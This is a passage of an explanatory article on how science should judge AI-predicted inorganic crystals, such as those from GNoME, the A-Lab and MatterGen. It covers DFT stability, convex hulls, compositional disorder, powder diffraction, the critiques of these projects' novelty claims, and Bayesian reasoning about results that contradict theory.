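# How science should treat AI-discovered materials and results that contradict established theory

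## Predicted crystals, robot laboratories and the disputes over them

Materials scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose crystals that nobody has made, and increasingly to plan, run and interpret the experiments that might make them. Since 2023 several groups have announced discoveries made this way, and specialists in solid-state chemistry have disputed the best-known announcements. The materials are inorganic crystals, such as oxides, phosphates and alloys, of the kind used in batteries, solar cells and computer chips. Other sciences face the same difficulty when a model's output contradicts accepted theory, but it is unusually concrete for crystals because a chemist can try to make the compound and examine the product.

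The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the catalogue chemists rely on for known crystals, has about 200,000 entries, according to *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The Materials Project, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory founded in 2011, and two other computed databases, OQMD and Alexandria, contain millions of hypothetical structures. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that each of the three lists on the order of 100,000 compounds as stable.

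### How a computer predicts a crystal

*Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids* (Bartel, 2022) defines a crystal by its composition (which elements it contains and in what proportions) and its structure (how the atoms are arranged in a repeating pattern). A prediction starts with a guess at both. One long-standing method is substitution, in which a program replaces one element in a known crystal with a similar one. Programs can also place atoms at random and let them settle. Newer generative models work much like image generators. They start with a random arrangement and adjust the elements, the positions and the repeating cell step by step until a plausible crystal emerges.

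Researchers next calculate the energy of the guessed structure, because atoms tend to rearrange into whatever has lower energy. The standard tool is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that calculates a crystal's energy from the density of its electrons. The calculation normally describes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, and it is approximate. *Screening 39 billion protostructures for materials discovery* (2026) puts the usual error at about 100 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. Bartel points out that much of that error cancels when researchers compare chemically similar compounds.

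DFT is also slow, so researchers train neural networks on millions of finished DFT calculations and use them as fast substitutes, as *MatLLMSearch* (2025) describes. Some searches now use these networks for the whole stability test. For example, *Conditional Generative Models Enable Targeted Exploration of MAX Phase Design Space* (2026) took the energies of the candidates and all their competitors from a learned model.

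Google DeepMind's GNoME combined neural networks with DFT. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, generated more than a billion candidates, discarded most of them with neural networks, ran DFT on the rest and fed the results back into training. Over six rounds, the share of proposed structures that were stable according to DFT calculations rose from under 6% to over 80%. These percentages don't measure how many of the structures can be made in a laboratory.

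### The convex hull

A compound is stable only if its energy is lower than that of every combination of other solids the same atoms could form. Researchers use the convex hull to make this comparison.

Take two invented elements, A and B. Suppose DFT gives −2.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom for pure A, −3.00 eV per atom for pure B, and −5.60 eV for one unit of the compound AB. The formation energy, which the Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)* page defines as the energy change when a compound forms from its components, is then

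−5.60 − (−2.00) − (−3.00) = −0.60 eV per unit of AB, or −300 meV per atom.

On a plot of formation energy against the share of B, pure A and pure B are at zero at the two ends, and AB is at −300 in the middle. The lines from A to AB and from AB to B form the hull. A point on the line between A and AB represents a mixture of A grains and AB grains, and its height is the mixture's energy. Any compound above the line can lower its energy by separating into those grains.

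Suppose software now proposes three structures (energies in meV per atom):

| Proposed structure | Formation energy | Hull at that composition | Position against the old hull | Position once all three count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₃B, first arrangement | −100 | −150 | 50 above | 80 above |
| A₃B, second arrangement | −180 | −150 | 30 below | on the hull |
| A₂B | −210 | −200 | 10 below | 10 above |

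The first arrangement of A₃B has a negative formation energy, so it would not decompose into pure A and pure B. It is still unstable, because its atoms have a lower energy as A plus AB. Such cases are common in real databases. Of 85,014 Materials Project entries that have the lowest energy at their composition, Bartel counts 46,582 (about 55%) that have a negative formation energy but lie above the hull.

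On its own, each of the other two structures lies below the old hull and looks like a discovery. But once the second arrangement of A₃B joins the hull, the line from it to AB passes below A₂B, and A₂B is no longer on the hull. Whether a structure is on the hull thus depends on which competitors researchers have already calculated. This is why Merchant and colleagues report two numbers for GNoME. They found 2.2 million structures below the hull of earlier databases, and 381,000 of these remained on the hull after the new structures were compared with one another. Their work also pushed at least 5,000 older "stable" entries off the hull, and they acknowledge that later discoveries could do the same to theirs.

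### Order, disorder and solid solutions

In an ordered structure, each element occupies its own sites. In many real crystals, two or more elements share the same sites at random, which chemists call compositional disorder.

A solid solution is a disordered crystal whose composition can vary continuously. The simplest example combines table salt (NaCl) and potassium chloride (KCl), the two ingredients of many low-sodium salts. Both have the same structure, in which metal and chloride ions alternate like the squares of a three-dimensional chessboard. In the shaker, they are only a mixture of separate grains, but they can also form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium ions occupy the metal sites at random and chloride ions occupy the rest. Its formula is Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, where x can take any value between 0 and 1.

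A computer could propose an ordered compound, NaKCl₂, with sodium and potassium each on their own metal sites. As predicted, this is a separate crystal with its own formula. But if the two metals mixed at random in the furnace, the product would be the familiar solid solution at x = 0.5.

DFT needs a definite element at every site, and Leeman and colleagues observe that the Materials Project contains no compositionally disordered compounds. A calculation at absolute zero also leaves out one reason atoms mix, which is that heat favours states with many possible arrangements. For an ideal half-and-half mix of sodium and potassium, this effect lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per metal ion, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 600 °C that is about 52 meV per metal ion, or 26 meV per atom, which is large enough to matter compared with the distances in the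 table above.

### Reading a powder pattern

Chemists usually identify what they have made by powder X-ray diffraction, in which they grind the product and put the powder in an X-ray beam. The regular layers of atoms scatter the rays strongly only at certain angles, so the detector records a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks reveal the size and shape of the crystal's repeating cell, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. A mixture of NaCl and KCl gives both sets of peaks, whereas the solid solution gives a single set, slightly shifted from those of the pure salts. An ordered NaKCl₂ could add further peaks, because ordering makes the repeating cell larger or less symmetrical.

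Those further peaks can be too faint to detect. Electrons scatter X-rays, so ions with the same number of electrons, such as potassium and chloride ions with 18 each, scatter them almost equally. Where two such elements might share a site, diffraction may not distinguish the ordered crystal from the disordered one. Leeman and colleagues add that a powder pattern inherently loses information, so many conceivable structures can produce the same pattern.

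Rietveld refinement is the usual way to identify the contents of a powder from its diffraction pattern. The analyst supplies a structural model for each phase, or distinct crystalline solid, thought to be in the powder. Software calculates the whole pattern those phases would produce, then adjusts cell dimensions, particle sizes, the amount of each phase and other parameters to match the measured pattern as closely as possible. Because the procedure can compare only the models supplied, a good fit is weak evidence if the analyst never tried the known compounds that might fit as well.

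### What a self-driving laboratory automates

In a self-driving laboratory, also called an autonomous laboratory, robots and software carry out this routine. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes automation from autonomy, which requires a system to interpret its data and make decisions accordingly. The laboratory it describes, the A-Lab at Berkeley, works with powders.

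Each target is a predicted compound that the laboratory tries to make. A model trained on published syntheses suggests up to five recipes for it, and a second model suggests a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the starting powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and take an eight-minute X-ray scan. A neural network identifies the phases from the X-ray pattern, and an automated Rietveld refinement checks this identification and estimates how much of each phase is present. If the target makes up half of the product or less, a planning algorithm uses the reactions observed so far to propose another recipe.

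People still drew up the list of targets, loaded the powders, dealt with breakdowns and took over the analysis when the automated refinement fitted badly. Identifying the phases matters most to a claim of discovery, because both the next recipe and the final count of successes depend on it.

### GNoME, the A-Lab and MatterGen

Papers on GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) and the A-Lab both appeared in *Nature* on 29 November 2023. Google DeepMind claimed to have found the 2.2 million structures described above with GNoME, and reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable ones. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, the company's announcement (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), compared the result to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Leeman and colleagues looked at a small fraction of the dataset and saw signs that it lists ordered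 variants of crystals already known in disordered form.

The A-Lab's paper was first published under a bolder title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. In it, the Berkeley team claimed to have made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The project's leader, Gerd Ceder, called this a "staggering 71% success rate" in Berkeley Lab's announcement (2023). Leeman and colleagues argued that none of the compounds was new. The team's *Author Correction* (2026) changed the count to 36 of 57 and explained that "novel" meant new to the platform.

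MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft, followed in January 2025. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used it to generate crystals with chosen properties, tried to synthesize four of its proposals and made one, a disordered form of TaCr₂O₆. Microsoft called this a novel material in its announcement, *MatterGen*, but Di Gianluca and colleagues point to a 1971 synthesis of the disordered compound.

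The three projects draw on overlapping data. DeepMind trained GNoME on the Materials Project, Berkeley chose its targets from the same database and cross-checked them against DeepMind's calculations, and Microsoft trained MatterGen on the Materials Project and Alexandria. If those databases list a disordered solid as ordered, the error can affect all three projects.

The teams also used different thresholds for stability. DeepMind's 381,000 structures lie on the hull. Berkeley accepted targets less than 10 meV per atom above it, and Microsoft counted anything within 100 meV as stable. The first arrangement of A₃B, 50 meV above the invented hull, would have met Microsoft's threshold but not Berkeley's.

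A threshold of this kind cannot establish what a furnace has produced or whether someone made it decades ago. Chemists at Princeton and University College London raised both objections to the A-Lab's results after publication, when they re-examined the diffraction data. It remains unsettled which checks an AI output should pass when it conflicts with what specialists accept, and who should make them.

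## What the result contradicts and how much evidence it needs

The checks a surprising result should pass depend on what it contradicts. A crystal that would violate conservation of energy and a crystal that no chemist expected might both seem impossible to a reviewer, but the first needs far more evidence. The first step is therefore to identify the belief that the result contradicts, which may be a well-tested law or theorem, a simplifying assumption within a theory, an empirical rule, a conjecture that most specialists believe, or just an expectation.

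### Five kinds of conflict

A conflict with a well-tested law is the most serious. In September 2011, physicists at OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. According to CERN (2011), the laboratory near Geneva that supplied the beam, more than 15,000 neutrino events indicated a speed about 20 parts per million above that of light. At that speed, neutrinos would cover the 730 km from Geneva about 50 nanoseconds sooner than light, which takes 2.4 milliseconds. Many earlier searches for deviations from Einstein's theory had found none, so CERN called a change to the theory unlikely and asked for independent measurements. A conflict with a theorem gives even more reason to doubt a result, because the result must contain a mistake if the proof is correct and its premises apply.

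Simplifying assumptions are much weaker than established theory. The Materials Project predicted a crystal, Mg₃NiO₄, in which magnesium and nickel occupy separate sites, and the A-Lab's team reported making it. Leeman and colleagues point out that the ordered crystal should produce an extra diffraction peak near 21.1°, which the measured pattern lacks. The rest of the pattern matches a solid solution of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years. The prediction failed because it assumed that each element occupies its own sites, an assumption researchers make to keep the calculation manageable. This failure does not contradict quantum mechanics.

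An empirical rule summarizes past cases, and its authority depends on how often it has held. The best-known rules for crystals are the five that the chemist Linus Pauling published in 1929. They describe ionic crystals, in which each positive ion (cation) sits inside a cage, or polyhedron, of negative ions (anions). Chemists used them for ninety years without a large statistical test. George, Waroquiers and colleagues (2020), in *The Limited Predictive Power of the Pauling Rules*, finally checked them by computer against about 5,000 known oxides:

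| Pauling's rule, in brief | What the known oxides do |
|---|---|
| 1. The relative sizes of cation and anion fix the number of anions around the cation | 66% of the tested surroundings agree |
| 2. The strengths of the bonds reaching an anion add up to its charge | About 20% of oxygen atoms agree almost exactly |
| 3. Polyhedra that share edges, and especially faces, make a crystal less stable | 63% of connected pairs share a corner, 27% an edge and 10% a face |
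| 4. Highly charged cations with few neighbours keep their polyhedra apart | 40% of structures are exceptions |
| 5. Each type of cation has the same surroundings throughout the crystal | About 70% of structures agree |

Only 13% of the oxides satisfy rules 2 to 5 together, or 20% when cations with more than eight neighbours are excluded. George and colleagues left rule 1 out of the combined test because the outcome would depend heavily on the ionic radii they chose. *Pauling's Rules for Oxide-Based Minerals*, a later conference abstract, defends the rules, calling the departures from rule 1 unsurprising and offering a more fundamental version of the rules. Still, most known oxides break at least one of the original rules, so an AI-proposed oxide that does the same is not unusual.

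Conjectures can look like laws from a distance, because specialists may have relied on them for generations. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that at least five positive fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. Nobody had a proof, but the conjecture stood until 1966, when Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer search that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

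Both sides of the equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ equal 61,917,364,224, as anyone can confirm with pencil and paper. Only the absence of known exceptions had supported Euler's sum of powers conjecture, so one checked exception was enough to disprove it.

Often a result contradicts only what people expected. Di Gianluca and colleagues melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that databases list as stable or nearly so. Two of them, the previously unreported TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, formed in the predicted ordered structure and made up 91% and 97% of their samples after a week at 1,000 °C. The databases gave TiPt₅Ge, which has germanium in place of silicon, a slightly larger margin of stability than TiPt₅Si, but that melt yielded platinum and a platinum–germanium compound, and the team could identify no phase containing titanium. A chemist who expected all three compounds to form,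 or none of them, would have been wrong, but these results don't contradict any theory.

Naming the conflict also helps settle what would count as a refutation. Colombo (2026), in *The seduction of correlation*, worries that AI results often come from statistical patterns with no explicit theory behind them, which leaves it unclear what would prove them false. That worry is fair for some models but applies less to a proposed crystal, because a definite structure implies definite diffraction peaks that a chemist can look for.

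### Why the crystal disputes are not AI against physics

The disputes over GNoME, the A-Lab and MatterGen mostly involve conflicts with a simplifying assumption. Neural networks proposed or screened many of the candidates, but the claims that they are stable rest on energies calculated with DFT, which is established physics. The objections also rest on established physics, in this case what chemists know about how elements mix in a furnace.

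DFT can be right that an ordered crystal has the lowest energy at absolute zero even when synthesis in a furnace produces a disordered one. Peng and Zhong (2026) explain in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* that atoms tend to be ordered at low temperatures and mixed at high ones. Leeman and colleagues acknowledge that some other synthesis might still produce the ordered Mg₃NiO₄.

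The mistake is to infer, from a structure's stability at absolute zero, that the furnace made that structure or that it is new. Peng and Zhong warn that AI workflows that ignore disorder may misjudge both stability and novelty. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports a manual inspection of GNoME structures that matched many of them to plausible disordered parents in the ICSD. None of this is a reason to revise quantum mechanics, or evidence that the neural networks learned the DFT energies badly.

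### Theory, instrument, software and data

Even when the conflict is clear, it does not follow which side is wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, puts the argument as a schema. Let T be a theory, A the auxiliary assumptions needed to get a prediction out of it, and O the predicted observation:

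If T and A are true, then O. But not O. Therefore T and A are not both true.

In a self-driving laboratory, A is a long list of assumptions, including that the powders match their labels, the furnace reached the set temperature, the diffractometer was aligned, the software's list of candidate phases contained the right one, and the database entry was correct. When a result conflicts with the theory, the error could be in the theory, the instrument, the software or the data, and logic alone can't show which.

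The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, including logic and mathematics, hence the name "Duhem–Quine thesis". Quine held that anyone can, in principle, keep any belief by changing enough of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that Quine thought people in practice change as few beliefs as they can, choosing those that matter least to the rest. Duhem left the choice of what to change to the "good sense" of scientists.

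Good sense can be a little more definite than this. It is reasonable to suspect first whatever fails often, costs little to check and supports little else. For an AI result in materials science, that suggests the following order:

1. The data. Is the sample, file or database entry what its label claims?
2. The software. Does a person or a second program, working from the raw data and trying the known alternatives, reach the same answer?
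3. The instrument. Does it give the right answer for a sample whose identity is already certain?
4. The simplifying assumptions. Did the calculation leave out heat, disorder or something else that matters here?
5. The theory.

The order isn't sacred. With well-worn software and a new detector, the instrument should come first.

At Gran Sasso the fault was in the instrument, and finding it took months. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (Giacomelli, 2013) describes how the physicists remeasured the delay in an 8.3 km cable that carried time signals down to the detector. In December 2011 they found that the cable was badly connected, which had added about 73 nanoseconds to the delay. Correcting for this made the neutrinos slower than light, which was equally unbelievable, so the group began to suspect a second error. A few days later colleagues from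 Strasbourg found signs of one, which the collaboration eventually traced to a miscalibrated clock. With both corrections, the neutrinos travelled at the speed of light.

The physicists kept looking because the corrected answer still disagreed with relativity. If correcting the cable fault had removed the anomaly exactly, they might well have stopped there, with the clock error still in their data. People who search for mistakes only while a result looks wrong tend to miss the ones that produce the result they expect.

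Evidence independent of the beam from Geneva also pointed to the cable. Some cosmic-ray particles pass horizontally through OPERA and then through another detector, LVD, about 160 m away. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), the collaboration's paper, reports in its corrected version that the time difference between the two detectors jumped in August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the fibre.

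Two episodes in astronomy show that suspecting the theory last can lead to a discovery but can also protect a wrong theory. In the 1840s, Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unknown planet. Observers found Neptune in 1846, less than one degree from the predicted position. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, by about 41 arcseconds per century in the 1898 measurement that Gillies quotes. Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun than Mercury, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, gave a shift of about 43 arcseconds per century without an extra planet.

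Proposing Vulcan was reasonable because it was the same kind of guess as Neptune, and astronomers could look for it. The order of suspicion protects a wrong theory when people blame an instrument or a dataset without testing it, or replace each failed excuse with another while the anomaly stays the same size in independent measurements. Good sense alone does little to prevent this. Duhem had written that even Newton's law of gravity was provisional, yet he rejected Einstein's relativity outright in a wartime booklet of 1915.

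### Hume and extraordinary claims

The classic discussion of how much evidence a surprising claim needs is David Hume's 1748 essay on miracles. Hume starts from the principle that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence. A miracle would violate a law of nature, and a law of nature has uniform experience behind it. Anyone who hears of a miracle should therefore ask whether it is less likely that the event happened or that the witness is mistaken or lying. Testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself.

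Philosophers still disagree about Hume's essay. Millican (2025) complains that scholars defending Hume have produced an "implausibly wide range of interpretations". Vanderburgh, writing in *Hume Studies*, quotes John Earman's verdict that the essay is "an abject failure" and argues that Earman is almost entirely mistaken. The useful part for judging a scientific result is the comparison between how surprising the result would be and how surprising an error would be. For example, a badly connected cable is much less surprising than a particle that travels faster than light.

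Hume's idea survives in the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces it through the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1812 and Marcello Truzzi's "extraordinary proof" in 1975 to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularized it in 1979 without defining "extraordinary". Deming calls a claim extraordinary only if a massive amount of evidence directly contradicts it. Being new, or unwelcome to most specialists, is not enough. The many stones people have seen fall are direct evidence against a claim that a stone hovered when released, but not against a claim that a machine can fly, because stones have no wings or engines. By this definition, the claim of faster-than-light neutrinos needed extraordinary evidence and the claim about TiPt₅Si did not, which seems right.

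Deming's argument is weaker in two places where it goes further. First, Deming says extraordinary evidence simply means a very large number of observations, so a million observations of weights falling would call for a million and one of weights hovering. But OPERA had more than 15,000 events, and the better evidence came from just seven neutrinos at ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory with its own timing system. Second, Deming holds that past failures count against a claim only if the conditions were identical in every respect. Taken literally, that would excuse almost any claim, since no two experiments are exactly alike.

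### Putting the maxim into numbers

Probability theory offers a more workable version, and *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* (2012), a blog post, defends the maxim on this basis. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. Prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

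If a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and a test comes out positive for 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones, then a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. It raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 18 to 999, a probability of about 1.8%.

If 100 of 100,000 claims are true, a test that passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones will pass 90 true claims and 4,995 false ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 claims that pass, or about 1.8%, are true.

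Each further independent test multiplies the odds by 18 again:

| Prior probability | After one positive test | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 24% | 85% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.7% | 99.98% |

In this version, the maxim requires more evidence for an unlikely claim, but not a special type of evidence. One ordinary test raises a claim's probability from 1 in 2 to 95%, while a claim that starts at 1 in 1,000 needs three such tests to reach 85%.

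The likelihood ratio also shows that some conflicts with theory are only weak evidence against a result. Suppose an AI-proposed oxide breaks at least one of Pauling's rules 2 to 5. Since 87% of known oxides do so, a real new oxide would presumably have about an 87% chance of doing so too. Even if every false proposal broke one of these rules, the likelihood ratio would be 0.87, and a reviewer who had given the oxide a 50% chance of being real should lower that only to about 47%.

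Supporting evidence can be just as weak. The A-Lab's target MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ is an ordered version of a known disordered compound. Leeman and colleagues note that the two versions' diffraction patterns differ mainly in a peak at 9.3°, and that the laboratory's scan began at 10°. The scan's likelihood ratio for order over disorder was therefore close to 1, however well the ordered model fitted.

### When the second test shares the first one's error

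The table assumes independent tests. Suppose instead that the second test uses the same software and the same list of candidate phases as the first. It still detects 90% of true compounds, but where the first test gave a false positive, the second repeats it 80% of the time instead of 5%. The second likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.80, or about 1.1, and the probability that the claim is true rises only from 1.8% to 2.0%. An independent test would have raised it to 24%.

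In the autumn of 2011, OPERA repeated the measurement at Gran Sasso with pulses only three nanoseconds long, recorded about 20 clean events and again found that the neutrinos arrived earlier than light would have. CERN announced that the test confirmed the accuracy of the timing. It did rule out an error in matching neutrinos to the much longer pulses of the original beam. But Giacomelli points out that the cable was still badly connected during this test. ICARUS used the same short pulses with separate timing and found no anomaly, and by June 2012 four experiments, including OPERA, had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

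Collecting more data from the same apparatus has a similar limit. With 15,000 events, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but a hidden fault still is. If there is even a 1% probability of a fault in such a timing system that would produce the same result, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100. A claim with a prior probability of one in a million would then have a probability of at most about 1 in 10,000.

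Crystal predictions can have the same problem. The Berkeley team's cross-check against DeepMind's calculations gave some protection against a numerical error in either set. But it provided almost no evidence about whether the elements would mix in the furnace, because both sets would miss mixing in the same way.

### Disputed priors and entrenched opinion

The usual objection is that nobody knows the prior. One chemist might put it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10, and the formula can make a prejudice look like a calculation. For crystals, past attempts give some guidance, but their success rates vary enormously. Three of Di Gianluca and colleagues' 34 targets formed a predicted ordered structure that nobody had reported before. They cite a group that succeeded with 15 of 16 targets from a single well-understood chemical family, and another that failed with all 15 of its candidates. With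 the test above, one positive result raises the probability to about 64% from a prior of 3 in 34, and to over 99% from a prior of 15 in 16.

This difficulty is real but manageable. A second independent positive result would raise the lower figure from 64% to about 97%, so people with quite different priors reach similar conclusions once the tests are good. Authors can also report the likelihood ratio separately and let readers supply their own priors. The exception is a reviewer who starts with a prior of zero, which no evidence can change.

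The false-positive rate deserves at least as much suspicion. A figure such as 5% covers only the errors somebody has thought of, and Duhem observed that a physicist can never be sure of having listed every possible explanation. OPERA's physicists checked for months and found no instrumental effect before they announced their result. Laboratories can estimate the rate by running the whole procedure, including the software, on samples they have already identified and counting how often it reports something new.

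Deming's main complaint is that the maxim entrenches orthodoxy. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America about 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cooling. Critics called this an extraordinary claim and warned that "spectacular stories" use up scientific credibility. Whatever the merits of the hypothesis, an impact breaks no law of nature, and calling the claim extraordinary did not test the evidence. An AI-proposed compound can easily be labeled extraordinary in the same way, merely because it looks odd to a specialist.

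Naming the conflict is a partial defence, because a critic who has to say which law or rule a claim breaks may find that it breaks none. Writing down the prior also helps, because it fixes how much evidence would be enough. A critic who sets it at 1 in 1,000 has in effect agreed to be largely persuaded by three positive results from independent tests of the kind described above, and would need a new reason to ask for a fourth. The same arithmetic applies to results that everyone finds plausible. At a prior of 1 in 2, about 1 in 19 of the claims that pass a single test are still false, and hardly anyone rechecks such claims.

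## Checking a predicted crystal before anyone makes it

At the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, attempting all 381,000 of GNoME's stable structures would take about 300 years. Researchers therefore have to use calculations alone to choose which ones to try making. Reviewers can use the same calculations to set a prior probability for a claim that someone has made one of these compounds. How much weight a structure's inclusion in GNoME's list should carry depends on how DeepMind compiled the list.

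### How DeepMind built its list

Merchant and colleagues generated candidates in two ways. In the first, a program took known crystals and swapped elements. Earlier programs had favoured swaps that are common among known compounds. The team changed the probabilities to allow rarer ones, and accepted only formulas that were absent from the Materials Project and OQMD. They also introduced partial swaps, which replace only some of an element's atoms. Their example is the double perovskite A₂BB′O₆, in which two metals, B and B′, occupy sites that a single metal fills in an ordinary perovskite. Replacing every atom of an element can't turn an ordinary perovskite into a double one. Partial swaps account for 232,477 of the 381,000 stable structures, or 61%.

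The second method started from a chemical formula alone. A neural network estimated whether any crystal with that formula would be stable. For each promising formula, the team generated 100 random arrangements of atoms and relaxed them with DFT. Programs usually discard formulas whose ionic charges don't balance. The team loosened this rule because it would exclude real compounds such as Li₁₅Si₄, and in later rounds also dropped it for partial swaps.

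For candidates with a structure, ten networks estimated the energy, and the team kept those predicted to lie within 50 meV per atom of stability. The threshold was deliberately loose because DFT would check the candidates that passed. By the last round, the networks' average error was 11 meV per atom. The team also recalculated some of the results with r²SCAN, a more accurate version of DFT. About 84% of the new two- and three-element compounds were still stable, as were 87% of the four-element compounds they tested, so the choice of approximation changed the result for roughly one in seven.

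Merchant and colleagues described the resulting list as "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". In their conclusion they named the entropy of atomic arrangements and "ultimately, synthesizability" as open problems. In the company's announcement, Merchant and Cubuk called the 380,000 structures promising candidates for synthesis. They also went further than the paper, writing that DeepMind had "multiplied the number of technologically viable materials known to humanity", although the calculations did not test technological viability.

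### What Cheetham and Seshadri found

The most detailed critique came from Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara. For *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, they read the first 250 of 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, a browsable subset of the released database on the Materials Project's website. They then counted the symmetries of all 384,870 entries in the full database and examined ten at random.

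Some of the 250 looked chemically impossible. TbSmF₃₀ has far more fluorine than its two metals can bind, and its proposed structure includes whole F₂ molecules, which no known fluoride contains. The chemists suspect that such entries appear because the energy of a gas is hard to calculate. The loosened charge rule probably contributed, since a rule that allows Li₁₅Si₄ will also allow some compounds that make no chemical sense.

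A more common problem was that predicted structures put elements on separate sites where chemists would expect them to mix. TbSmSeO₂, for example, has separate sites for terbium and samarium, although their ions have the same charge and similar radii (0.92 and 0.96 Å). If they mix, the crystal has the same structure as La₂SeO₂, which chemists have known since 1960. Other entries were close relatives of known compounds, such as an arsenate with almost the same structure as the corresponding phosphate. About 11% of the database (41,667 entries) contains radioactive promethium, actinium, protactinium, technetium, neptunium or plutonium.

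The symmetry counts showed that the ordering problem affected far more than a few entries. Crystallographers sort crystals into 230 symmetry types called space groups. The two most common among known crystals, *Pnma* and *P*2₁/*c*, account for about 16% of the ICSD but only about 2% of GNoME's database. GNoME's four most common space groups all lack a centre of symmetry and together contain about a third of its structures. Only one of the ICSD's 24 most common groups lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of the ICSD. Placing two similar elements on separate sites lowers a crystal's symmetry, so widespread artificial ordering would produce this pattern.

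Cheetham and Seshadri found a matching known structure, usually one of higher symmetry, for all ten random entries. For example, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ becomes the known Zr₄Ir₂N structure if hafnium, zirconium and niobium share sites. Ten is a small sample, but if only 74% of the database had such matches, ten random entries would all have them only about one time in twenty.

The chemists proposed that an important prediction should be credible (a laboratory could make it), novel (more than a trivial extension of known compounds) and useful. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions, and concluded that DeepMind had reported a list of proposed compounds but no new materials. But they thought the underlying approach was sound, called one of the ten predictions impressive, and expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds.

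Usefulness, novelty and credibility are not equally fair conditions. Usefulness matters if DeepMind claims to have found technologically viable materials, but a chemist can discover a compound that has no use. Novelty depends on what counts as the same compound, which is a separate question from whether a prediction is right. Credibility is the condition that calculations can test before anyone makes the material.

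### The 736 structures that others had made

DeepMind's paper already contained its best answer to doubts about credibility. The team had worked from database snapshots taken in 2021. Chemists elsewhere kept making crystals during the search, and 736 experimental structures in the ICSD match structures that GNoME produced independently. The announcement's examples include Li₄MgGe₂S₇, an optical material, and Mo₅GeB₂, a potential superconductor. Merchant and Cubuk wrote that these matches show the predictions "accurately reflect reality".

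The matches show that the method finds real, ordered crystals it had not been given, but not how often it does so. The 736 matches are about 0.2% of the stable list. That is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the other crystals on the list. The count also excludes failures. If a chemist made TbSmSeO₂ and found terbium and samarium mixed, the number of matches would stay at 736.

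Merchant and colleagues also report that GNoME's database contained 2,202 of the 3,182 compositions the Materials Project had added since the snapshot, and that the two databases agreed on the structure of 91% of those 2,202. This is reassuring about the search, but like the Berkeley team's cross-check, the test compares one set of DFT calculations with another and can't reveal disorder.

The 736 matches are compatible with the chemists' result of ten out of ten, because a list of 381,000 could contain thousands of real ordered crystals and still consist mostly of artificial ones.

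### How many candidates survive a filter by mistake

The cheapest check is to ask how rare stable crystals were among the candidates and how often the filter errs. Suppose a search generates a million candidates and 1% of them, or 10,000, are truly stable. A neural network recognizes 90% of the stable ones (its recall) and wrongly passes 5% of the rest:

| | Candidates | Pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
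| Stable | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Unstable | 990,000 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 58,500 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 candidates that pass the filter, about 15%, are stable. This share, called the filter's precision, depends on both the filter and the share of all candidates that are stable, just as a claim's final probability depends on its prior.

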